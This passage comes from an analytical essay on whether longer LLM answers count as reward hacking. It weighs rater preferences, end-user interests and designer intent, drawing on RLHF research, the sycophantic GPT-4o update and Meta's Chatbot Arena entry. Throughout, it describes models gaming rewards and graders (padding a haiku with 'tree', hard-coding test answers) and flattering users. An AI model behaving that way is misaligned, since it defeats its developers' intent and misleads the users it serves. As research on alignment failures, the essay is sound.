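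Overruling raters doesn't always change how models rank by much. *The State of HUMAINE*, from the research recruitment company Prolific, describes a study in which members of the public talk to two anonymous models and choose between them. By June 2026 the study had gathered about 50,000 decisive votes from some 23,700 people. Prolific distinguishes preference, meaning what people pick, from taste, the sense that an answer is "actually good rather than merely liked". It re-ranked 51 models after removing the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence, and the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.99. A defender of the raters can object that language models supplied the scores for this adjustment, so a machine's judgment replaced part of the public's, but the adjustment made little difference to the ranking. Length had little to do with winning, and the wordier model was if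 anything slightly less likely to win. These are the company's own figures, and they concern whole conversations with recent models. They suggest that a preference for length depends on who is rating and what they compare, so one has to establish that it exists in a particular dataset before deferring to it.

Deference is harder to defend in the case of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its A/B tests, which compare users' reactions to two versions, had seemed to show that the small number of people who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable results and, The Decoder reported, later called that decision a mistake. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also weakened the main reward signal.

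The people in those tests were end users trying a product, so the case bears only indirectly on paid raters. A defender of the raters could also reply that a small, short test is weak evidence of what people like, and that the remedy is better ratings, collected from more people over a longer period. This is a good reply if the users themselves later turned against the update. If they had kept liking it and only OpenAI had objected, more ratings would still have favored the flattery, and a defender of the raters would have to accept it.

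### Raters who disagree

The discussion so far has treated the raters as having a single preference. The theory in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* also assumes one gold reward behind all the choices and treats any disagreement as noise around it. Real raters have different preferences, and training has to combine their choices.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. In the paper's opening example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American scholarship for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention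 the grant less, which is a small convenience for the majority but a serious loss for the students who need the money.

Length can divide raters in the same way. In this invented example, 60% of raters mildly prefer the long answer about sleep and 40% strongly prefer the short one.

| Raters | Value of the long answer | Value of the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% who mildly prefer long | 6 | 5 |
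| 40% who strongly prefer short | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 4.4 | 6.2 |

If every rater chooses the answer they value more, the long answer wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly scores the long answer higher, and with a penalty as small as the one Ouyang and colleagues used, the trained policy again almost never gives the short answer. The average value to the raters falls towards 4.4, although a policy that always gave the short answer would average 6.2.

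Analysing the same comparisons differently would not solve this problem. Suppose the strengths of preference were reversed, so that the 60% valued the long answer at 8 and the short one at 2, while the 40% valued them at 5 and 6. The long answer would now be better on average, by 6.8 to 3.6, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value.

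Comparisons do reveal something about how strongly raters prefer an answer if individual raters are inconsistent. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values in the table as scores, a rater in the 60% group chooses the long answer only 73% of the time, and one in the 40% group almost never does. The long answer wins 44% of all comparisons, so the reward model favours the short one, as the averages do. But if the differences in value counted three times as much in each choice, the long answer would win 57% of comparisons and come out ahead again. More consistent raters therefore reveal less about the strength of their preferences, and genuine preferences of the kind assumed here, which would be the same tomorrow, reveal the least.

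Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad this can get. They describe ordinary RLHF as fitting the preferences of a "mythical" representative user, who need not resemble any real one. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method delivers, in the worst case. Let values run from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be how sharply choices respond to differences in value. If each person supplies one comparison, the distortion of any method is at least

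$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

At $s = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. RLHF can do much worse when training must also keep the policy near the base policy, and its distortion can then grow exponentially in $s$. Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no rival would beat in a head-to-head vote, reaches the best possible guarantee for large $s$. These results describe the worst cases that the raters' choices don't rule out, and results on a typical dataset may be far better.

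With more than two answers, it also becomes unclear which one the raters' choice is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives each answer's average chance of beating another. Suppose the example also includes a medium, 300-word answer on sleep, and the 60% rank the answers long, medium, short, while the 40% rank them medium, short, long. The long answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. The medium answer beats the long one only 40% of the time, but everyone prefers it to the short one, so it averages 70%. The reward model therefore scores the medium answer highest, although 60% of the raters would choose the long answer over it. If the company had never included the medium answer, the long one would have come first. The designers' choice of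 pairs therefore changes which answer scores highest, even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

No reward model could copy these raters exactly, either. If the long answer beats the medium one and the medium one always beats the short one, a single set of scores implies that the long answer almost always beats the short one, but these raters prefer it only 60% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model may explain every individual's choices but not those of the whole population. The row of the earlier table in which the reward model matched the raters perfectly therefore assumed that the raters agree, or disagree only in ways that a single set of scores can express.

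Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport. If the 60% claimed to like the medium answer least, its average would drop to 40% and the long answer would win. Most paid raters probably don't think this far ahead, but people who expect to use the model might.

The raters' side can reply that Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model ranks answers by average value if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Disagreement does harm when it is lopsided, as in the sleep example, where a minority feels far more strongly than the majority. Even then, it isn't obvious that the minority should win. Comparing a 6 from one person with an 8 from another assumes that both use the same scale, an assumption that a simple vote doesn't need. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could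 be dangerous.

### One policy for everyone

The most direct reply to the 60/40 example is that it isn't reward hacking. The reward model matched the vote correctly, and the policy followed it without exploiting an error. People want different things, but the company gave them all the same thing. Giving the long answer to those who prefer it and the short one to the rest would raise the average value to 6.8, higher than any single policy could reach. On this view, disagreement among raters is a reason to personalise the model.

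The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues supports this reply. If the raters' average value is the true reward, the reward model scores the long answer higher while the true reward is higher for the short one, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated from the start. The reward model therefore never qualified as a proxy for the average, and the policy can't have hacked it. Skalse and colleagues would still call the two rewards hackable, but their condition shows only that the two scorings conflict.

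Personalisation requires knowing who wants what, and a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues can at least show where people disagree. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that preferences depend on something missing from the model's input. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged harmlessness. On each half alone, the answers' text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in one version's estimated scores. On the combined data it accounted for 53%, so the model had detected the conflict without being given each rater's instructions. The same method could flag answers whose length divides raters, although it wouldn't identify the people on each side.

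Background information about people may not help much in predicting which answers they prefer. In Prolific's data, age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of how people judge. Adding a rater's own past reasoning gave an improvement of about a percentage point in predicting which whole answer they would choose. Preferences about length may be easier to learn, because a person can ask for a short answer. People do differ on length, since Prolific's participants praised the same models for being thorough and complained about their "walls of text".

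Many people will never state a preference, but the company still has to choose how long their answers should be. They get 600 words if it goes by the raters' vote and 100 if it goes by average value. The raters chose between answers, but nobody asked them how to combine those choices, so the designers have to decide.

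## The end users' interests as the standard

A company pays for ratings because it wants its model to give good answers to end users. It asks raters because they are available and can compare thousands of pairs of answers. Suppose raters prefer a 600-word answer about sleep, but it leaves the user who asked worse off than a 100-word answer would have. The policy has then scored well with the raters at the expense of the users they were supposed to represent. The raters' sincere preference doesn't excuse this, because it mattered only as evidence of what would be good for users.

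Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, support the first half of this argument. They write that raters typically judge how well an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness, rather than expressing "their preferences as end users". They treat such judgments as information about what we care about, not as the thing itself. But they would have everyone affected negotiate a standard for good assistance, rather than make users' preferences the new target.

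A rater's preference can be genuine and still differ from what the end user wants. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual marks of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, survives rewording of the question, predicts what the person actually chooses and fits with their related attitudes. The paper also notes that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will be perfectly consistent, so no consistency check will reveal that the user meant something else. Such a rater could choose a 600-word answer every time, even when the user wanted something they could do that night.

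### Rating an answer and using it

Raters compare two answers side by side, so they notice when the shorter one lacks a tip that the longer one includes. A user who asks how to sleep better sees only one answer and doesn't notice if it leaves out a tip about morning light. The rater also doesn't usually know whether that user works nights or has already given up coffee.

At 240 words a minute, the long answer takes two and a half minutes to read and the short one 25 seconds. The company pays the rater for that time but not the user. A user who gets the short answer can also ask for more, but raters compare the two answers as if each were final. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that judgments confined to a single session favour whatever pleases at the next turn over effects that appear days or weeks later.

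The largest difference is that the user acts on the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define an answer's worth to the user by what happens after the conversation ends, at time $k$:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the user does then, and $r$ measures how good that is by the user's own preferences. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later times, and $N$ is long enough for the results to appear. For the sleep question, the sum covers the following weeks of better or worse nights but leaves out the time spent reading, which one would have to subtract separately.

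A rater who has just read an answer can only forecast $U$, and the answer itself influences the forecast. A policy can therefore score well by giving better advice or by making the results look better than they will be, which Liang and colleagues describe as "opening a path to reward hacking". They found this pattern in simulated shopping advice and similar tasks, mostly with a language model in place of human raters. If raters are not misled, a policy cannot exploit their forecasts this way, but the raters can still knowingly prefer the long answer and suffer none of its drawbacks.

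The usual test of a reward model won't expose this difference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns raters working under strain, points out that checking against further choices from the same raters can't reveal a bias they share. By the same reasoning, a reward model could predict all the raters' choices and still be wrong about users' interests.

### Three readings of what serves a user

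"Interests" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things with which designers could align an AI system:

- the person's instructions
- their expressed intentions
- their revealed preferences, meaning what their behaviour shows they prefer
- their informed (or "ideal") preferences, meaning what they would want if they were rational and informed
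- their interests, meaning what is objectively best for them
- values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it

Instructions and intentions do little to decide between the two answers. "How do I sleep better?" doesn't mention length, so both answers follow the instruction, and the person may not have had a length in mind. Values matter most when other people are affected, and the length of an answer about sleep affects few of them. The other three correspond roughly to three readings of the users' standard: what users choose, what they would choose if well informed, and what advances their goals.

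Choices are the easiest of these to observe. But Gabriel sees no clear reason to give them authority, since people sometimes choose things that harm them, whether from ignorance, addiction or other causes, and adapt their preferences to what they can get. A user who has only received long answers may have come to expect them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also warns that an assistant with access only to revealed preferences may serve short-term goals at the expense of long-term well-being.

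An informed user would know how long the answer takes to read, which tips they would follow and how they would sleep afterwards. Anyone applying this interpretation has to correct the preferences that people actually show, and so has to decide what counts as informed. Better information also doesn't guarantee better goals, since, in Hume's view, which Gabriel cites, a fully informed and instrumentally rational person could still want something self-destructive.

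The goals reading depends on results. It is narrower than Gabriel's notion of interests, which includes health, education and relationships whether or not the person was thinking of them. It counts only the goal that made the person ask, which here was to sleep better.

The three readings can lead to different judgments of the same answer. A user who likes to understand things might pick the long answer about sleep over the short and medium ones. If she knew what would follow, she would slightly prefer the medium one, because although she enjoys the long answer's explanations, it would lead her to try five changes at once and keep none of them. Even the short answer would improve her sleep more than the long one, because she would follow it.

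The table illustrates this with invented numbers. As before, the reward model scores the short, medium and long answers 4, 6 and 8. The base policy gives the short answer half the time and the medium answer the other half, while the optimised policy always gives the long one.

| Reading | Short | Medium | Long | Base policy | Is the proxy hackable? | Does hacking occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
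| What she chooses | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | No | No |
| What she would choose if informed | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | Yes | No |
| What advances her goal | 5 | 7 | 4.5 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

On the first reading, the raters were good stand-ins for a user who likes what they like. The argument from stand-ins therefore doesn't apply to users who would make the same choice as the raters, unless it relies on one of the other readings. Anyone who says that long answers fail users needs to specify which reading they mean.

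Designers sometimes combine the readings. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, lists immediate desires and final goals separately and asks the model to balance them. It also calls reliance on the model acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", which is close to the informed reading.

### Measurement and differences between users

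One objection is that nobody can measure users' interests well enough to use them as a standard. If someone sleeps better for a month, one chatbot answer is a small cause among many. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on long-term outcomes is sparse and noisy, so training drifts towards more plentiful signals. But they argue that validated psychological questionnaires can already measure several of these outcomes. Some drawbacks of longer answers, such as reading time, are even easier to record.

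The objection holds against anyone who calls long answers reward hacking by this standard without measuring whether users benefit from the extra length. Until someone measures that, it is unknown whether the long answers are reward hacking, because the raters' approval doesn't show that users benefit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Personality may play a part. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, a preliminary study with only ten users, more extraverted users found information-rich answers less appealing.

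Expertise probably matters more. If a beginner and a sleep physician both ask how caffeine affects sleep, the beginner may need 600 words of explanation, and the physician may want one figure. The beginner could equally get lost in detail that the physician would welcome, but in either case no single length serves both.

This is a problem for a policy that gives everyone the same answer, but less of a problem for the standard. The beginner and the physician needn't disagree, because each can accept that the other needs a different answer. A policy could often infer which one is asking from the wording of the question, or it could ask. The standard still needs a rule for adding up gains and losses when the policy can't tell them apart, and the users' interests don't supply one.

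### The charge of paternalism

If users keep choosing long answers, it seems presumptuous for a researcher to say that short ones would be better for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of who has the standing to define a person's flourishing: the person, their community, an AI company, a democratic institution or some combination. This objection is weak against the first reading, which defers to users' choices, but much stronger against a standard of objective interests.

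According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, an act is paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will do them good. Judging an answer doesn't meet the first condition, because a researcher who concludes that a 600-word answer served the user badly has not stopped anyone from reading it.

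This reply is correct but a little too easy, since people usually make such judgments in order to change the model. Suppose the company responds by making 100 words the default. Users can still ask for more, so the change resembles what behavioural economists call a nudge, which changes how options are presented without removing any. Defenders of nudges argue that every arrangement of options favours some of them, and a chatbot also needs some default length. A model that refused to elaborate, or dropped the advice to see a doctor because users rarely follow it, would be much closer to real interference.

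It also matters whose ends the standard uses. The encyclopedia distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends themselves. Telling the user that a long list of tips won't help her sleep concerns her means, while telling her that she ought to care more about sleep than about understanding it concerns her ends. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) similarly treats paternalism as unjustified when a helper advances their own conception of someone's interests instead of that person's. The goals reading stays within weak paternalism, the safer kind, if the goal really is the user's, but a company can easily guess that goal wrong. Anderson and colleagues would limit the risk by making a mode trained for long-term well-being optional, with stated objectives that the user can override.

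Deferring to the raters has the same problem as relying on the researcher's opinion. It lets paid strangers decide how much a user should have to read, and the user hasn't consented to that either.

### Hacking or the wrong target

Even if long answers serve users badly, "reward hacking" may be the wrong name for the problem. Anderson and colleagues write that optimising a substitute for users' long-term flourishing echoes the classic concerns about reward hacking. But if the raters prefer long answers and the reward model copies their preference exactly, every step of the training worked. Nothing in the training data represented the users' interests, so one could say that the company chose the wrong target.

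However, the policy's lack of access to users' interests doesn't rule out reward hacking. The boat that circled for points had no access to its designers' wish that it finish the race, yet people readily call its behavior hacking.

A better dividing line is the first condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, that the proxy correlates with the true reward over the base policy's answers. The formula for the best policy under a Kullback-Leibler penalty shows why this matters. When $\beta$ is large, so that training moves the policy only slightly, the change in the true reward is approximately

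$$J_T(\pi^*) - J_T(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big(P(y), T(y)\big)$$

The covariance has the same sign as the correlation. If both are positive, a little optimisation helps users, and any harm comes from optimising too much. If both are negative, optimisation harms users from the start.

Suppose the base policy gives the short answer 49% of the time, the medium answer 49% and the long answer 2%. Suppose also that the reward model scores them 4, 6 and 8 respectively, exactly as the raters value them. The two rows below use different invented values for the users' interests.

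| Users' values for short, medium, long | Base policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 4.5 | 5.97 | 6.29 | 5.27 | 4.5 |
| 7, 5, 4.5 | 5.97 | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.5 |

Both rows start and end at the same values, and the long answer serves users equally badly in both. In the first row, the raters were useful guides to users' interests until optimisation pushed the policy towards an answer on which raters' preferences and users' interests disagreed. "Hacking" fits this case, and a larger penalty would have prevented the harm. In the second row, the short answer was always better for users, but the raters preferred the medium answer to it. "Wrong target" describes this fault better. A larger penalty would only reduce the damage, and to remove it the company would have to collect different judgments or ask different people.

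## The designers' intent as the standard

Most informal definitions of reward hacking compare what a model learned with what its designers intended. Under these definitions, training on the wrong target is enough to count as reward hacking, because the company doesn't get the model it meant to build. This holds whether the raters were good guides until optimisation went too far or poor guides from the start.

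### Intent in the informal definitions

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over. Krakovna and colleagues write that this is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve its objective. It is still a failure for someone who wanted the blocks stacked.

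They apply the same test to rewards learned from people. Gaming can occur if the reward model misses "the true reward function that reflects the designer's preferences". In their example, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp. The raters assumed in this report are not fooled, but the wording covers their case too, because a reward model that copied sincere raters exactly would still be wrong if the designers wanted something else.

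More recent definitions also use the designers' intent as the standard. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes hacking as "an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behavior", and gives user ratings as an example of a proxy for helpful conversation. Turner, in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, describes the observed cases as models finding unintended "solutions", such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. Turner argues that these models aren't pursuing reward for its own sake. Neither account requires attributing an intention to the model.

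The best argument for this standard is that it explains the cases everyone agrees on. The racing boat had no raters or end users, only designers who wanted it to finish the race. If its behavior counts as reward hacking because it went against their intent, it would be odd to ignore the designers' intent when the trained system is a chatbot.

Raters have a role in training only because the designers gave them one, and the designers would stop using their ratings if the resulting models were bad. Someone who commissions a house doesn't have to accept an extra storey because the builders sincerely prefer tall houses. Designers can also aim to serve end users, in which case an answer that fails users doesn't meet the designers' intent.

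### Developers' wishes and users' wishes

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, separates two behaviours that are both called reward hacking. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model earns high reward during training through a strategy that "developers would have preferred R not assign high reward to", where $R$ is the reward function. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in the prompt. The standard for task gaming is the user's intention, since the model does well on a measure it knows about while defeating the user's purpose.

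One of the post's examples of task gaming is a request for a haiku about nature, with a warning that it will be graded on syllables and the number of nature words. The first five words of the answer are all "tree". According to the post, models can learn this kind of cheating even when the reward isn't faulty, for instance from training on documents about reward hacking.

Long answers can fit the definition of misspecified-reward exploitation. If the designers wanted about 200 words on how to sleep better, and the reward model gave a 600-word answer a higher score, then training reinforced behavior they would have preferred it not to reinforce. The post mentions a similar case, in which a preference model rewards the word "genuinely" more than its developers intended. It calls such cases trivial and unconcerning, but they still meet the definition, even if every rater likes the word.

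Task gaming is usually the wrong description of a long answer. A user who asks "How do I sleep better?" sets no measure for the model to satisfy, and 600 words of sound advice do what the user asked. The term would fit better if the user had asked for three bullet points and the model had written 200 words in each. It would also fit if the model had padded its answer because it knew an automated grader favoured length.

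The post recommends reserving "reward hacking" for the training sense. In that sense, whether long answers count as reward hacking depends entirely on what the developers wanted, which some developers have described in published documents.

### What developers have written about length

OpenAI sets out how it intends its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the document, lists response length, tone and personality among the things OpenAI wanted to shape. In the first version, from May 2024, a model in conversation "defaults to using markdown format and a talkative style". (Markdown is the notation that produces headings and bullet points.) When another program would read the output, the model was to use minimal formatting and leave out conversational text.

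The same version contained a default on length, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*: "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". OpenAI explained that detailed answers can be informative but that redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money.

OpenAI listed excessive verbosity among ChatGPT's limitations a year and a half before it made talkativeness a default. The two statements are compatible, since a model can be talkative without being excessively verbose, but neither specifies the length at which a talkative response becomes excessively verbose.

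The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) keeps the distinction between conversation and output for programs. It calls for exactly the requested content and format when a program will use the result, and encourages clarifying and follow-up questions only in conversation. It also calls for leaving out unnecessary details that the model is unsure of.

The worked examples show more about length than the rules do. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, the approved answer is one sentence. When a user asks for a tweet announcing a discount on baked goods, the approved answer offers three drafts, each with a note on when to use it, and ends with a question about the user's brand. The answer marked as a violation is a single short tweet. OpenAI objects that the short tweet merely repeats what the user provided, so this is not a preference for length itself. Still, a designer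 who approves of the three-draft reply is willing to give people much more text than they asked for.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) describes depth and format as defaults that users and developers can change. A default is the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic more generally asks the model to attend to standards that people leave unstated. People often leave the right length for an answer unstated.

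None of this clearly rules out a 600-word answer about sleep. Someone could defend the answer as thorough or criticize it as inefficient. The criticism is stronger against particular parts, such as a closing rule of thumb that repeats the lists above it, than against the total length.

Researchers have begun to measure how well models follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts and had language models judge the answers of 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. A test like this can catch a model that breaks a clear rule. But to apply it to "thorough but efficient", the judge would have to decide how many words efficiency allows, which the designers left open.

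### Intent at more than one level

OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to give helpful answers, and it wanted answers that raters preferred as a means to that end. A policy that always writes the 600-word answer, because it has correctly learned that raters prefer it, carries out the means the designers intended. It has hacked the reward only if the long answer is not helpful in the sense they had in mind.

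It seems natural to give the designers' aim priority over the ratings, because if they discovered that the ratings led away from helpfulness, they would change the ratings and keep the aim. There is also evidence that the objective people give a learning algorithm is a poor guide to what they intend, even when they are trained in the subject and the task is small.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, to train an agent in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 time steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination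 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each person's reward function and checked whether it did as well at the actual task as the best policy for that task. 83% of the reward functions passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when the two were in opposite corners. The people who wrote the reward functions wanted them to work for any placement, so the other 53% had failed to encode the task.

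This usually happened because people scored each situation by how good it looked, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy was to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking looks sensible. The agent could collect 0.3 at almost every step by staying at the water and drinking, while a trip to the food risked a run of −1s if it became thirsty on the way.

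An agent that learned to do this would have followed its reward function faithfully without giving its designer what they intended. So training on raters' choices doesn't show that a company wanted whatever the raters liked. The study covers only hand-written rewards in one small domain, so we can't infer from it how often companies make the corresponding mistake with human ratings.

A more important difference between the grid world and a chatbot is how easily the goal can be measured. Booth and colleagues gave their participants the goal as a number, the count of steps without hunger, so anyone could check whether a reward function served it. They acknowledge that such a measure is hard to specify in many settings. Helpfulness is one such case. OpenAI says that what it means to be "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and results from value-laden decisions.

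Designers who dislike a 600-word answer about sleep can't refute a rater who sincerely finds it helpful by repeating that they wanted helpfulness. The long answer defeats their intent only if they had something more specific in mind, such as an answer that a tired person can read in under a minute. If they had only the general aim, the raters' interpretation of it is as good as their own, and a model that learned that interpretation has arguably done what they asked.

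### Intent settled after the result

Designers may have no length in mind until they see what training produces. The LessWrong definition allows for this because it refers to what developers "would have preferred", which they can decide afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues put unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and Move 37 at the other. The Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, and the move surprised human experts and turned out to be pivotal. The researchers acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

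The designers' intent is an easy standard to abuse because designers can revise their account of what they intended. A company could call 600-word answers a success while customers like them, then call them reward hacking once customers complain, even though neither the model nor the raters had changed.

Publishing the intention in advance is a partial remedy. OpenAI writes that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". But when training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI may change either the behaviour or the Spec, and changing the Spec turns unintended behaviour into intended behaviour. The Spec usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it "a living document", and OpenAI notes that its older models score slightly lower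 because the tests apply newer policies. A model could therefore fail a test of a length rule written after it was trained.

An objection made after the fact can still be fair if the designers would have made it beforehand. The circling boat's designers would have rejected its behavior at once if someone had described it to them, so their later complaint reflects an intention they already had. The same test applies to the sleep answer. Designers who would have said no to 600 words can call the result reward hacking, even if they first said so after release. Others would have had no view, or would have disagreed with their colleagues. (Dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec.) For them, the later objection is a new decision about what the model should do, and the old model didn't violate it.

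Rogero's definition is also hard to apply to verbosity because it includes the word "unexpected." OpenAI traced long answers to its trainers' preferences in 2022, so a company that trains on similar choices today can expect similar results. Expecting a result isn't the same as intending it, since a person who takes an allergy pill knowing that it causes drowsiness doesn't take it to be drowsy. But if the company expects longer answers, can prevent them and goes ahead anyway, it has at least accepted them. The verbosity then seems to be a known side effect rather than a strategy that surprised the designers.

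### Designers who want approval

The discussion so far has treated the raters' approval as a means to something else. Some designers may want approval itself, in which case a style that wins it succeeds by their standard.

Meta may have been in this position in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 Maverick. It announced that an experimental chat version of the model had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, which put Meta in second place. Visitors to the site vote between two anonymous answers, and its operators can adjust the scores statistically for style. Meta described the experimental version as optimised for conversationality, and its answers tended to be long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The site's operators objected that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. When they tested the version that people could download, it came in around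 thirtieth place.

If Meta built the experimental version to win votes, its chatty style wasn't reward hacking by Meta's own standard, because the model achieved the goal of pleasing voters. Chatbot Arena's operators wanted to compare models that people could use, and they objected to which model Meta had entered, not to how it had learned to write.

If Meta instead wanted a high score as a sign that Maverick was a good assistant, then the experimental version raised the score without improving the assistant that Meta released. That is much closer to reward hacking, except that the company, rather than the model, chose the strategy. Meta's conduct fits either reading. It valued the votes enough to advertise the score, yet it didn't release the version that had earned them. Without better evidence of what Meta wanted from the experimental version, the designers' standard can't settle whether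 its style was reward hacking.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in the same month is a clearer case of designers wanting more than users' approval. The company released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, although early tests with users had been favourable. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

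OpenAI's Model Spec had included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025, two months before the update, so the company did not invent that standard in response to it. But users were already complaining publicly when OpenAI withdrew the update, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the rule and the complaints each contributed to that decision.

People may reward both flattery and long answers in a quick comparison. OpenAI had already written a rule against flattery, but on length it had asked for both thoroughness and efficiency. A company that withdrew a model for writing 600 words about sleep would therefore have a weaker claim that the model had gone against its stated intent.

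A company could also intend something that is bad for its users. OpenAI has committed to optimising answers for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Suppose another company wanted long answers because they kept people reading next to its advertisements. If its model learned to write them, it would not be reward hacking by the designers' standard, however bad the answers were for users. Someone who accepts this standard can still condemn the long answers, but the objection is to the company's aim. A reward that matched that aim more closely would only make the answers worse for users.

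## Whether reward models copy the raters' preference or exaggerate it

Long answers can be reward hacking by the raters' own standard if the reward model gives length more weight than the raters do, but not if it copied their preference accurately. Researchers can measure which has happened.

A model's long answers don't by themselves show that its reward model exaggerated the raters' preference. Even if the reward model copies the raters' choices perfectly, optimisation can make nearly every answer long, because it turns differences in score into behaviour that can be far more one-sided than those choices. The reward model may also copy the choices inaccurately, and it has to extrapolate if the policy starts to write answers longer than any the raters compared.

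### Three datasets from 2023

In 2023 Singhal and colleagues trained versions of LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, on three collections of paired answers. Only one, WebGPT, records explicit choices by human raters. The second, Stack, uses technical questions from the StackExchange forums and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one written under a worse prompt, such as one asking for an unhelpful answer, is treated as the rejected one.

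| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Gain in reward from training | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain in reward at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Wins against the base policy, standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
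| Wins against the base policy, training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The preference rates in the first row are modest, and they are the same in the 2023 paper and its later conference version. Only the 55.7% measures what raters chose.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers. This average is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the gain comes from writing longer answers. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from length.

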